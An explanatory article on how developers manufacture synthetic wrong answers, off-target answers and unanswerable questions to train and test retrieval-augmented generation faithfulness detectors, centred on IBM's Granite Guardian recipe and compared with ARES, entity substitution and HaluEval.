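# Synthetic negative examples for evaluating faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation

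## What does a RAG faithfulness detector check, and why does it need negative examples?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. The documents supply facts that the model never learned and let readers check the answer. Models still add claims that are not in the documents, or misstate claims that are. A faithfulness detector is a classifier that flags such answers, and its developers need examples of these failures to train and test it. Real failures are scarce and expensive to label, so developers often create failures, called synthetic negative examples, from question-answering datasets whose answers are correct.

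### One triple, three relations

A detector works on a triple of one question, one context (the retrieved text) and one answer. In an invented example, the question is "When did the Marrow Point lighthouse switch to electric light?" The context is "Builders finished the Marrow Point lighthouse in 1871. Its lamp burned paraffin until 1924, when the keepers switched to electricity. The lighthouse closed in 1988." The answer is "In 1924."

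Groundedness, or faithfulness, means that the context supports every claim in the answer. Answer relevance means that the answer addresses the question, and context relevance means that the context pertains to the question. A RAG system can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

| Context | Answer | Context relevant? | Answer grounded? | Answer relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the lighthouse | "In 1924." | yes | yes | yes |
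| History of the lighthouse | "In 1931." | yes | no | yes |
| History of the lighthouse | "Builders finished it in 1871." | yes | yes | no |
| Report of a storm that broke its windows | "In 1924." | no | no | yes |

The storm report shows that the criteria are defined separately but tend to fail together. If the context lacks the date, no answer that gives a date can be grounded in it.

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for scoring RAG systems without reference answers, measures faithfulness with two prompts. The first has a language model split the answer into short statements, and the second has it decide whether the context supports each one. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total, F = |V| / |S|. "In 1924, with a lamp from Sweden" contains two statements about the lighthouse, one of them supported, so it scores 0.5. A detector usually has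 to give a yes or a no instead. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole answer its strictest sentence label, so one unsupported sentence makes the answer unfaithful.

For answer relevance, Es and colleagues have the model write several questions that the answer would fit, then average their similarity to the original question. The measure penalises incomplete and padded answers but doesn't test whether an answer is true, so "In 1931" counts as relevant. TruLens' *The RAG Triad* sets out the same three checks, one for each pair among question, context and answer. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) treat failures of these checks as three risks for IBM's detector models to flag.

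Checking groundedness also requires the question more often than the definition of groundedness suggests, because a short answer such as "In 1924" is not a claim on its own. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an answer a to a question q as faithful if the passages support the statement "the answer to q is a".

Context relevance is the least settled of the three. Es and colleagues want a context to contain nothing superfluous, so they score the share of its sentences that help to answer the question. By that measure the lighthouse history scores one third, even though it answers the question. Padhi and colleagues require only that the context be pertinent to the question. Filice and colleagues instead ask whether the context is sufficient, meaning that some faithful answer exists. A passage about the lighthouse's electricity bills is on topic but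 may omit the date of the switch. Anyone who writes "questions that the document does not answer" has to decide whether such a passage counts as relevant.

### Supported and true are different things

Suppose the keepers really switched in 1926 and the context contains a misprint. The answer "In 1924" is then grounded but false, and "In 1926" is true but ungrounded. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) makes the same distinction, and the annotators for *ragR* (2026), an evaluation package for the R language, received written instructions to judge support by the supplied context alone. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, the answer is a hallucination even though it is correct.

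An answer can be mostly true even when the retrieved passages support less than half of it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split long answers from four small open models into single claims and labelled each claim for truth and for faithfulness to the retrieved passages. Depending on the model, 89 to 91 percent of the claims were true but only 35 to 45 percent were faithful, so a perfect faithfulness detector would have flagged mostly true claims. For the Llama 3B model, the totals imply that at least 85 percent of the unfaithful claims were true. Much of the unfaithfulness comes from the prompt, which told the models to draw half of their details from their own knowledge.

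Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that a RAG checker should flag false claims but not true information missing from the retrieved text. Bang and colleagues separate truth from consistency, because testing truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial, while testing consistency requires only the text the model received. A detector that sees only the triple can check consistency but not truth. In TruLens' phrase, an application that passes such a check is free of hallucination "up to the limit of its knowledge base".

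An ungrounded claim either contradicts the source or cannot be confirmed or refuted from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of error intrinsic and the second extrinsic. Its example of an intrinsic error is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the article gives 2019. In the lighthouse case, "In 1931" is an intrinsic error and the lamp from Sweden is an extrinsic one.

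The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic errors has moved over the years. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, sorted errors by where their material came from. They classed a summary's description of Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor" as an intrinsic error because it misused a name from the article, although the article did not contradict the claim and only failed to confirm it. Bang and colleagues instead define "extrinsic" in relation to the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition of Ji and colleagues requires a single explicit source. RAG always has one, so that definition fits here, and Chen and colleagues use it for their RAG benchmark.

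Most problems with factual accuracy come from extrinsic errors. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90 percent of these errors in 2020 summarizers were factually wrong, whereas the proportion was nearly reversed in the Llama 3B answers. How often an unsupported claim is also false depends on the model, the prompt and the subject, so a detector's groundedness score cannot be used as a factual error rate.

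### Counting hits and false alarms

The vocabulary has a trap in it. People who build training data call a failing triple a negative example. People who evaluate detectors call the thing to be found the positive class, and what a faithfulness detector has to find is the failing triple. A negative example is therefore a positive in the metrics. Suppose that a detector judges 1,000 triples, of which 300 are ungrounded:

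| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded (negative example, positive class) | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Grounded | 160 | 540 | 700 |

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 240 / 400 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of ungrounded triples that the detector flags: 240 / 300 = 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.80 / (0.60 + 0.80) = 0.69.
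- The false positive rate is the share of grounded triples that the detector flags by mistake: 160 / 700 = 0.23.

An F1 score means little unless the reader knows which class is positive, and papers differ on this. Filice and colleagues make the faithful answer the positive class. On the same 1,000 triples, that convention gives a precision of 540 / 600 = 0.90, a recall of 540 / 700 = 0.77 and an F1 of 0.83, although the detector has not improved. Their recall differs too, because they divide by the number of questions that the passages can answer, so a system that writes poor answers loses recall even if its detector is flawless. Fadeeva and colleagues use a third convention, with false claims as the positive class.

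Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how common failures are. If the detector's recall and false positive rate stay fixed but half of the triples are ungrounded, as in the question-answering part of HaluEval (a benchmark of prompted errors), precision rises from 0.60 to 0.78. If only 5 percent are ungrounded, precision falls to 0.16, which means about five false alarms for every ungrounded triple correctly flagged. A balanced synthetic test set can therefore make a detector look much more precise than it is in use.

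Most detectors give each triple a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. AUC, the area under the curve, measures performance without requiring that choice. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ungrounded triple scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike F1, AUC is not affected by the share of failures in the test set, so it is easier to compare across datasets. However, it does not show whether any single threshold is good enough to use.

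### Why developers manufacture failures

Existing question-answering datasets are the obvious source of triples. A typical entry contains a question, a passage, and a correct answer that the passage supports. Such entries include no unfaithful answers, so a classifier trained only on them cannot learn to tell faithful answers from unfaithful ones.

A minority of real model outputs contain failures. Chen and colleagues report that 29.1 percent of answers are hallucinated in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a hand-labelled corpus, and 35 percent in their own TRIVIA+. For TRIVIA+, they picked questions where a strong model's answer overlapped little with the reference. At RAGTruth's rate, collecting 1,000 errors would require labelling roughly 3,400 answers.

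To label an example, an annotator has to read the context. In TRIVIA+ the average context is 9,300 characters and the longest is 94,000, and whether a detail is supported may depend on one clause in the middle. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77 percent of the time. When two of them agreed, accuracy was 89 percent, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sample. Labeling with a language model is cheaper but no more accurate. Its labels matched the human ones on 74.9 percent of TRIVIA+. Fadeeva and colleagues had a search-equipped model label claims for truth, and found it was right on 90 percent of the claims it marked true but only about 40 percent of those it marked false or unverifiable, which is the class that matters here.

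A developer can manufacture negative examples by choosing an error first and then producing an answer that contains it, so the label is known without searching collected answers for errors. Es and colleagues did this for WikiEval, a small test set built from 50 Wikipedia pages. They had ChatGPT answer without the page to get a less faithful answer, and instructed it to answer incompletely to get a less relevant one. To get a less relevant context, they added sentences from linked pages. Human annotators then compared each pair of answers.

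Chen and colleagues distinguish organic errors, which occur in a model's natural responses, from injected ones, which someone creates by editing a text or prompting a model to hallucinate. WikiEval's answers without the page are close to the boundary between the two, since ChatGPT was answering the question normally and only lacked the source. Prompting for a wrong answer produces errors that are less like organic ones. They are what the generator, the model that writes the negatives, generates as plausible mistakes, and models may not make the same mistakes when answering normally. The labels assigned by this method can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues call the control it offers an "illusion", because the generator may ignore the instruction and write a supported answer, and the unedited answers used as faithful examples may contain organic errors.

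The effect of such flaws depends on whether the negatives are used for training or testing. In training, a wrong label, or a feature such as length that gives the label away, pushes the detector towards the wrong rule. A sound test set will show that the detector is worse, and the developer can then repair the data. In testing, the same flaw makes the score inaccurate, and the problem can't be detected from the score itself. If the same method generates both sets, a detector can learn that method's quirks in training and score higher on the test because of them.

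In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on organic answers, noise in the test labels changed measured F1 far more than noise in the training labels. Training a detector on noisy labels lowered its F1 on clean test data from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. A language model prompted with a few examples had a true F1 of 0.69, but it scored 0.93 when another prompted model supplied the test labels. Randomly flipping 15 percent of the test labels lowered its measured F1 to 0.61.

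## How does one seed question yield three kinds of negative?

IBM's Granite Guardian recipe, published in December 2024, produces all three kinds of failure from one seed, an entry in a question-answering dataset that contains a question, a context and a correct answer. IBM gave the seed to a language model in a single prompt, and the model wrote a correct answer, an answer that misses the question, a wrong answer, and a new question that the context does not answer. IBM then turned these outputs into yes-or-no training examples for its detector.

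### The seeds

Padhi and colleagues took their seeds from HotpotQA and SQuAD v2, two datasets of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia text. A SQuAD question is about one paragraph, while a HotpotQA question requires combining facts from two articles. In both datasets the answer is usually a short phrase such as a name or a date.

They added two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, for groundedness only. Both are for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Each entry has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. In an invented example, the premise is "A man in a red coat is selling fish at the harbour." The hypothesis "A man is selling fish" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "The harbour is empty" is a contradiction. "The man caught the fish himself" is neutral, since the premise doesn't say whether he did.

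A premise-hypothesis pair converts easily into a groundedness example, with the premise as the context and the hypothesis as the answer. It needs no generator, because people wrote the hypotheses and chose the labels. But it contains no question, so it can't test the two relevance criteria. The premises are also short, and in SNLI they are photo captions, which don't look much like the passages a search component returns.

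### One prompt, four outputs

The prompt has slots for a document, a question and a short answer. In it, Padhi and colleagues ask the generator for four things:

- a correct answer, which agrees with the short answer;
- a non-relevant contextual answer, which comes from somewhere in the document but does not answer the question;
- an incorrect contextual answer, which also comes from the document but answers the question wrongly;
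- a non-relevant question, which is not relevant to the document but "should seem like it is relevant".

They also tell the generator to think step by step and vary its responses, and they supply a worked example to imitate. The example document has two short entries. One describes Peggy Seeger, an American folksinger who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and whose husband was the singer Ewan MacColl. The other identifies "Ewan MacColl" as the stage name of James Henry Miller. The question is "What nationality was James Henry Miller's wife?" and the short answer is "American". A reader has to work out that Miller is MacColl, that MacColl's wife was Seeger, and that Seeger is American.

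Step 1 expands the short answer into a sentence: "The nationality was James Henry Miller's wife is American." The faulty grammar is in the original prompt.

Step 2 picks a sentence from the document that is about the right person but not about her nationality. The sentence describes Seeger's fame and years in Britain, and the generator turns it into the answer that Miller's wife has spent over three decades living in Britain.

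Step 3 derives a mistake from the same sentence. Someone who reads that Seeger lives in Britain might conclude that she is British, so the incorrect answer is "The nationality was James Henry Miller's wife is British."

Step 4 is to find something the document leaves out. The document does not name Seeger's father, so the non-relevant question is "What is the name of Peggy Seeger's father?"

After the reasoning, the example lists the four results in a fixed order with a marker between them, so a program can separate them. The generator then does the same for the seed.

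The reasoning steps make the generator find a sentence in the document before it writes an answer, which is why the wrong answer is plausible. The correct and incorrect answers differ in a single word, so a detector can't tell them apart by length or phrasing and has to check them against the context.

The instruction to draw the wrong answer from the document also limits the kinds of error the recipe can produce. For the Marrow Point lighthouse, it would be unlikely to produce "In 1931", a date absent from the context. It would more likely produce "The lighthouse switched to electric light in 1988", which gives the date of closure as the date of the switch. Maynez and colleagues, who classified errors by the source of their material, would call this an intrinsic error.

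Padhi and colleagues define the groundedness risk more broadly than that, to include fabricated information, misread context and extrapolation beyond what the context states. The prompt produces misreadings and extrapolations, and "British" is a bit of both. It does not call for pure inventions such as the lamp from Sweden. The closest examples in the training data would be the neutral pairs from MNLI and SNLI, whose hypotheses add details that the premise doesn't mention. Under the definition, neutral pairs should count as ungrounded, along with contradictions. But Padhi and colleagues do not report how they converted the three labels into two. They may have dropped the neutral pairs, in which case the detector would have been trained on few invented details.

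### Which criterion each output fails

The worked example gives these results when the three answers go with the original question and context, and the new question goes with the original context:

| Output | Example | Context relevant? | Answer grounded? | Answer relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | wife is American | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-relevant contextual answer | wife has lived in Britain for over 30 years | yes | yes | no |
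| Incorrect contextual answer | wife is British | yes | no | yes |
| Non-relevant question | name of Seeger's father | no | no answer to judge | no answer to judge |

The design is attractive because each negative fails exactly one criterion. If the non-relevant answer were also false, a detector trained on it might learn to spot falsehood instead of irrelevance.

Padhi and colleagues write that non-relevant answers lack "accurate or pertinent information", but their example, the sentence about Seeger's years in Britain, is accurate according to the document, just not pertinent. Their formal definition of the risk fits the example better because it allows an irrelevant answer to be factually correct. They illustrate the risk with a question about the month in which the Australian football season originally began, and an answer that gives the month in which it begins now.

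They describe the incorrect answers as "not factually correct or relevant to the context provided". This mixes truth with groundedness and also adds relevance, although "British" is a relevant answer to a question about someone's nationality. The passage about Seeger doesn't rule out that she also took British nationality, but the answer is ungrounded because nothing in the passage supports it.

Of the three negatives, the non-relevant question fits its description least well. Padhi and colleagues describe such questions as ones that do not "align with or pertain to" the context, but a question about Peggy Seeger's father does pertain to a document about her, even if the document doesn't answer it. Under their definition of the context-relevance risk, a context can fail by being on a different topic, coming from an unrelated domain, or containing information that doesn't help in forming a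 response. The Seeger document fails only in the last way. The same is true of an example elsewhere in the paper, which pairs the question "What is the history of treaty making?" with a passage about what signing a treaty implies.

Although the definition refers to pertinent information, the examples teach the detector a stricter rule, that a context is relevant only if it contains an answer. This is close to what Filice and colleagues call sufficiency. The rule suits a developer who wants to know whether the system can answer at all. It works less well for filtering out off-topic search results, because the detector will also flag on-topic passages that are merely incomplete.

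The recipe also reverses what happens in a working RAG system, where the user's question is fixed and the search component may return the wrong text. The recipe keeps the text fixed and changes the question. This doesn't affect the label, since the question and text are mismatched either way. But people wrote all the questions that fit their context and the generator wrote all the ones that don't, so a detector could learn to recognise the generator's style of question. The answers do not have this problem if both the correct and the incorrect ones come from the generator.

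### From an output to a training item

Padhi and colleagues store each example in four fields (prompt, response, context and label) and then copy it into a fixed template. The template starts with an instruction that describes the detector as a safety agent and specifies which message to inspect. Next come the messages, followed by the definition of one risk. The template ends with the question of whether the message is harmful according to that definition, which the detector must answer "Yes" or "No". This wording comes from the model's other use, detecting violent or abusive text, so an answer with the wrong date counts as "harmful" here. "Yes" means that the risk is present, so negative examples are labeled "Yes".

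The detector sees only two parts of the triple at a time, and the criterion determines which two.

| Criterion | What the detector sees | Item labelled "No" | Item labelled "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | context and answer | wife is American | wife is British |
| Answer relevance | question and answer | wife is American | wife has lived in Britain for over 30 years |
| Context relevance | question and context | the original question | the question about Seeger's father |

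If IBM used the outputs in all of these ways, one seed gave six training items, three of each label.

The pairing explains why the prompt first has the generator turn "American" into a sentence. A groundedness detector that does not see the question could not assess the bare word "American", but the full sentence includes the content of the question.

It is unclear whether IBM trained on these full sentences. Padhi and colleagues write that they used the questions and responses "from the seed datasets" as their positive samples, and the responses in those datasets are short phrases. In the 2025 conference version, they refer to "the correct answer and original question from the seed dataset", which fits either reading. They included a rewriting step, which suggests that they used its output. If they did not, the grounded examples were a word or two long and the ungrounded ones were whole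 sentences, so a detector could have predicted the label from the length.

The outputs could supply more than these six items. The sentence about Seeger's years in Britain is grounded, so it could serve as a groundedness item labelled "No". "British" addresses the question, so it could serve as an answer-relevance item labelled "No". Padhi and colleagues mention neither use. Without such items, the detector learns to pass only correct answers from HotpotQA and SQuAD v2, and it isn't trained to pass a wrong answer as relevant or an off-target answer as grounded.

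IBM started from the instruction-following versions of its 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 models. The input was the filled-in template, and the target was the single word "Yes" or "No". Training ran for up to seven passes over the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and IBM kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set. The instruction-following models worked better as a starting point than the base models. Padhi and colleagues suspect this is because earlier safety training had already taught the instruction-following models to separate desirable from undesirable text.

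### From tokens to a risk probability

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns a likelihood to every token that could come next. The detector's verdict is its first token. To get a score as well as a verdict, Padhi and colleagues look at the k likeliest candidates for that token, with k set to 20, and add up the likelihoods of all the forms of "Yes" and all the forms of "No":

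score(unsafe) = Σ exp(LL(u)), over the candidates u that contain "yes"

score(safe) = Σ exp(LL(s)), over the candidates s that contain "no"

LL is the log-likelihood of a token, so exp(LL) is simply its likelihood. They ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces when matching. They then take the logarithms of the two scores and apply a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The softmax undoes the logarithms, and what remains is a ratio:

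probability of risk = score(unsafe) / (score(unsafe) + score(safe))

Suppose the detector reads the document about Seeger and the answer "British". Its candidates include "Yes" at 0.62, "yes" at 0.08, "No" at 0.20 and "no" at 0.05. The unsafe score is 0.70, the safe score is 0.25, and the probability of risk is 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74. The calculation ignores the remaining 0.05, which is spread over other tokens.

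The detector's verdict can conflict with the probability of risk. If "Yes" has a likelihood of 0.40, "No" has 0.35 and "no" has 0.15, the detector reports a risk because "Yes" is the most likely single token. But the probability of risk is only 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Such cases will be rare when the model is confident, but a developer who sets a threshold should apply it to the probability and ignore the verdict.

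IBM's released code is slightly stricter than the formula. Padhi and colleagues define the sets so that any token containing "no" counts towards the safe score, which would include "not" and "now". The code in IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, the model card for a later release, counts a token only if it equals "yes" or "no", ignoring spaces and capitalization.

The same card gives an example of a groundedness score. In the context, Jonas Mekas first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat* on July 16, 1964, and Mekas was born on December 24, 1922. The answer gives his date of birth as the date of the screening. The detector returns "Yes" with a risk probability of 0.997. The prompt produces exactly this type of error, a detail from the document in the wrong role, so the high score is unsurprising. The score reflects how much more probability the model assigns to one word than to another. It doesn't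 guarantee that 997 out of 1,000 answers with this score are ungrounded, and reading it that way requires checking it against labelled answers first.

### What the paper leaves out

Padhi and colleagues print the prompt in full, but not enough else for anyone to reproduce the data.

The paper does not name the model that generated the RAG negatives. It names two Mixtral models for its synthetic data on harmful requests, and the same models may have written the negatives. The choice matters because all the labels depend on the generator's reading of the document. If the generator misses a sentence that names Seeger's father, the "non-relevant" question can be answered from the document and its label is wrong.

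The paper describes no filtering, and no second model or human annotator checks that the incorrect answer is really incorrect or that the new question is unanswerable. The human annotation it reports, on about 10,000 prompt-response pairs, all concerns harmful content.

Padhi and colleagues don't give the number of items, either in total or by source. The closest they come is a remark in the conference version that the data was balanced across risk categories from the outset, so they gave every category equal weight in training. It is therefore unclear how much of the groundedness data came from the prompt. MNLI and SNLI together hold about a million human-written pairs, several times the number of questions in HotpotQA and SQuAD v2, and IBM could have drawn most of its groundedness examples from them. Groundedness is also the only one of the three criteria that the paper tests on benchmarks.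 Its results therefore can't show how much the prompted wrong answers contributed, and they provide no evidence about the off-target answers or the unanswerable questions.

The treatment of SQuAD v2 is the strangest gap. Padhi and colleagues state that each seed includes a question, a context relevant to it and a correct response. That is untrue of about a third of SQuAD v2, whose authors added questions that the paragraph does not answer. IBM could have handled these entries in several ways:

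- It could have left them out, which would fit the description of the seeds.
- It could have used them directly as context-relevance negatives. They are on topic and unanswerable, like the question about Seeger's father, and people wrote them, so they would have weakened the link between the label and the generator's style.
- It could have run them through the prompt with the answer slot empty. The generator would then have had to make up a "correct" answer, and the original question would have entered the data as one that fits its context. Both labels would be wrong.

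The conference version adds to the uncertainty because it names SQuAD v2 but cites the 2016 paper that introduced the first SQuAD, in which every question has an answer. If IBM used the older dataset, the problem disappears. The most likely explanation may be a citation error, but neither version of the paper makes clear which dataset IBM used.

Padhi and colleagues also don't specify which form of HotpotQA they used for the seeds. One form adds eight distracting articles to the two useful ones, and a wrong answer is harder to detect with ten articles than with two. The worked example has two. They also don't compare the full recipe with a version that lacks one of its parts, so the value of the step-by-step reasoning, for instance, is unknown.

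### Later releases

IBM has since released several new versions of Granite Guardian, but their model cards do not describe a new recipe for the RAG data. The version 3.1 card attributes better performance on hallucination and jailbreak risks to additional synthetic data in a single sentence, and IBM's online documentation has a similar sentence that mentions RAG by name. Neither specifies the seeds, generator or prompt.

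Version 3.2 probably used the same recipe. According to IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, engineers removed about 30 percent of the 3.1 model's parameters and retrained the rest on the same data. The example code for this version reads a confidence level, such as "High", that the model writes after its verdict, instead of computing a probability from token likelihoods as before.

IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.3 8B* (2025) brought a larger change, because it can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For the Warhol example, the model copies out the relevant sentences, notes that the document dates the screening to July 16, 1964 and that December 24, 1922 is Mekas's birthday, and marks "on December 24, 1922" as the error. The reasoning follows a fixed layout of relevant sentences, rationale and faulty words, which suggests that IBM trained the model on explanations in that form. The 2024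 recipe does not produce such explanations, since its generator reasons about how to construct an error and its detector is trained only to answer "Yes" or "No". IBM has not described where the new explanations came from or whether the underlying negatives are the same.

IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, from April 2026, has a new prompt format and reworded definitions. A document is now irrelevant if it "fails to adequately address the question at hand", which is closer than the 2024 wording to what a model would learn from the question about Seeger's father. In the model card's groundedness example, the model still receives the document and the answer but not the question. On synthetic data, the card repeats the general sentence and refers readers to the 2024 paper.

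One related model, an experimental IBM detector, uses a different source of data. Featherless AI's *granite guardian 3.2 8b factuality detection*, the hosting company's page about the model, names ELI5-Category as the seed dataset and describes a pipeline that uses a separate tool to assess factuality. ELI5 contains internet forum questions with paragraph-length answers, so this detector's negatives start from much longer texts than "American".

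## How else are wrong answers made?

IBM's prompt has the generator use a sentence from the document to write a plausible wrong answer. Other methods keep either less or more of the context, from the crudest, which take an answer from an unrelated passage, to the most careful, which change a few words in a long correct answer.

### Borrowed and contradictory answers

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that trains one detector for each of the three criteria. It starts from passages in the developer's own field, a handful of example questions and answers, and at least 150 or so human-labelled triples, which it later uses to correct the detectors' scores. It doesn't need a question-answering dataset.

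ARES first has FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, write a question about each passage. It then searches for the passages that best fit the question, and drops the question if the original passage does not rank first. This filter removes vague questions such as "When did it close?", which would fit hundreds of passages. It doesn't check the answers, which FLAN-T5 XXL also writes, using the question and the passage.

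The resulting triples are the positive examples. ARES makes negatives in two strengths, in equal numbers:

| | Wrong passage | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | a random, unrelated passage from the same collection | an answer that the model wrote for another passage |
| Strong | another passage from the same document, or one of the ten most similar by keyword search | a contradictory answer that the model writes on request |

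A weak negative answer to the question about the Marrow Point lighthouse might be "About forty fishing boats", taken from a passage about a harbour. It is neither grounded nor relevant, so it can serve as a negative for both criteria. But such answers are easy to spot because they usually share no subject with the question or the passage. Swapping in an answer from another passage also can't produce a misreading of the context, because the context isn't used to make the answer.

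For the strong negatives, the prompt has the same layout as the one for correct answers, but its example answers are incorrect or contradictory. The model continues the pattern without being told to make a mistake, and might write "In 1871" or "The lighthouse never had electric light". The developer controls the type of error only through the examples, and ARES has no step to confirm that the new answer is wrong.

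Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the contradictory answers as negatives for answer relevance as well as faithfulness. This conflicts with Padhi and colleagues' definition, under which "In 1871" is a relevant answer to a question about a date. In one ARES test example, the question is where a film character lived before he killed two people, and the answer is Los Angeles. In the passage, he was in Puget Sound before the murders and went to Los Angeles afterwards. ARES labels the answer irrelevant, but under IBM's recipe it would be relevant and ungrounded. Two detectors of "answer relevance" trained on these recipes would therefore tend to disagree about plausible wrong answers.

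### Replacing a name or a relation

The smallest edit that makes a sentence false is often to replace one name, date or number. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) call this an entity error when correcting that one entity would make the whole sentence true. Their example gives Lionel Messi's birthday as June 12, 1987 instead of June 24. In a relation error, the entities are right but a verb, preposition or adjective links them wrongly, as in the claim that Messi acquired the football club PSG. A simple program can replace entities if it has a list of names. Replacing a relation usually takes a language model, because the new word has to fit the sentence.

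The developer also needs a rule for choosing the new entity. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) describes several. Corpus substitution replaces the original answer with another of the same type from the dataset, such as one person with another. Type swap substitution uses an answer of a different type, which produces nonsense. Popularity substitution uses an entity of the same type from Wikidata within a chosen popularity range, to test whether a model relies more on its memory when the name is famous.

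These rules change the context but not the question, which reverses the roles of the two answers. If a program changes 1924 to 1931 throughout the lighthouse history, "In 1931" becomes the faithful answer, and the original answer, "In 1924", becomes unfaithful even though it is true.

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, made 99,094 samples in this way from SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with longer documents. One sample changes a passage about Lourdes so that the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori in 1858. "Kiyomori" is then the faithful answer, and "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" is the unfaithful one. The negative is the answer a model would give from memory if it ignored the passage. A detector that relies on its own knowledge of Lourdes would wrongly pass it.

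The procedure has four steps:

1. A program that recognises names collects 76,953 of them from the SQuAD passages and sorts them into eight types, including people, places and dates.
2. For each question, it looks for a name in the passage that matches the answer.
3. It draws a replacement of the same type, between 0.3 and 3 times as long, and replaces every occurrence of the old name.
4. It discards unsuitable results, for instance if the new name was already in the passage or the old one occurred more than ten times.

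The run took about 5.5 hours on one machine without a graphics processor. It succeeded for 56.7 percent of the 174,640 question-answer pairs. In 64 percent of the failures, the answer matched no recognised name, often because it was a description, a common noun, or simply "yes" or "no". Substitution therefore leaves out many ordinary questions. It also can't produce an off-target answer, a faulty inference or an invented detail added to a correct answer.

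Ju and colleagues intended the data mainly for training models to follow the context when answering, and they have not yet trained any model on it. But each record contains both versions of the passage and both answers, so a developer of detectors could form four triples from it, two grounded and two ungrounded. Each passage and each answer would appear once under each label, so a detector couldn't predict the label from either one alone.

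The edits rely on string matching, which can introduce errors. In one edited passage, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and there is a mention of the Amritsar White Sox. The edits also leave pronouns unchanged, so a passage may call a woman "he". All 200 samples passed an audit, but it covered only SQuAD and checked only whether the new name was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed and its length was reasonable.

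An example from TriviaQA suggests a more serious problem. The question asks which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the new "faithful" answer is Sri Lanka. Yet the printed excerpt of the modified passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. If the excerpt is accurate and nothing else in the passage overrides it, the two labels are reversed. The matching rule allows such cases because an answer can match a longer name that contains it, and the program then replaces only the longer name.

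Deleting part of the context produces a different error. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) concerns a system that writes a response from a list of arguments. Removing one argument from the list leaves the response with a claim that has no source, which is an extrinsic error. The response itself is unchanged, so it has no traces of being deliberately generated with an error. The method works only if none of the remaining arguments makes the same point. This deletion and the reverse edit, which adds an argument that the response doesn't cover, turned 312 error-free examples into 667 faulty ones.

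### Prompting by error pattern

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, told the generator which kinds of mistake to make. They took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and gave ChatGPT the passage, the question and the right answer for each. The prompt asked for an answer that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect, and it described four patterns with examples:

- Factualness: the answer contradicts the passage or contains fabricated information. In the example, the passage identifies the road as U.S. Highway 60 and the wrong answer is U.S. Highway 70.
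- Comprehension: the answer misunderstands the context and intention of the question.
- Specificity: the answer is too general or too specific.
- Inference: the answer does not follow from the passage, because of faulty reasoning.

These patterns allow a wider range of errors than IBM's prompt, including pure inventions. But HaluEval labels them all "hallucinated", although they do not all fail the same criterion. The specificity pattern accounts for 5,102 of the 10,000 answers. "In the twentieth century" is too general an answer to the lighthouse question, but it is true and the context supports it. The prompt also specifies a factually incorrect answer, so ChatGPT may have avoided such cases. If it sometimes included them, a groundedness detector trained on the data would learn to flag supported answers.

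The prompt limits the wrong answer to "about 5 more words" than the right one. HotpotQA answers are so short that this rule permits a large gap in length, which a detector can use to tell wrong answers from right ones.

ChatGPT wrote two candidate answers for each question, one after receiving the complete instructions at once and the other after receiving them piece by piece in a conversation. A second prompt asked ChatGPT to pick the "best and correct" answer. The examples in that prompt paired a right answer with a wrong one, but both candidates were meant to be wrong. ChatGPT would therefore choose the more convincing one, which Li and colleagues kept as the harder test.

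If ChatGPT accidentally wrote one correct answer, this selection prompt would favour it, and it would enter the data labelled as a hallucination. *THaMES* (Liang, Arun and colleagues, 2024) instead adds up the scores of two models that check whether the source supports an answer, and keeps the candidate with the lowest total. That should make the labels more reliable, but it favours errors that existing detectors already catch. Liang and colleagues criticise HaluEval for not guaranteeing the most distracting wrong answer, but their own rule doesn't select for it either.

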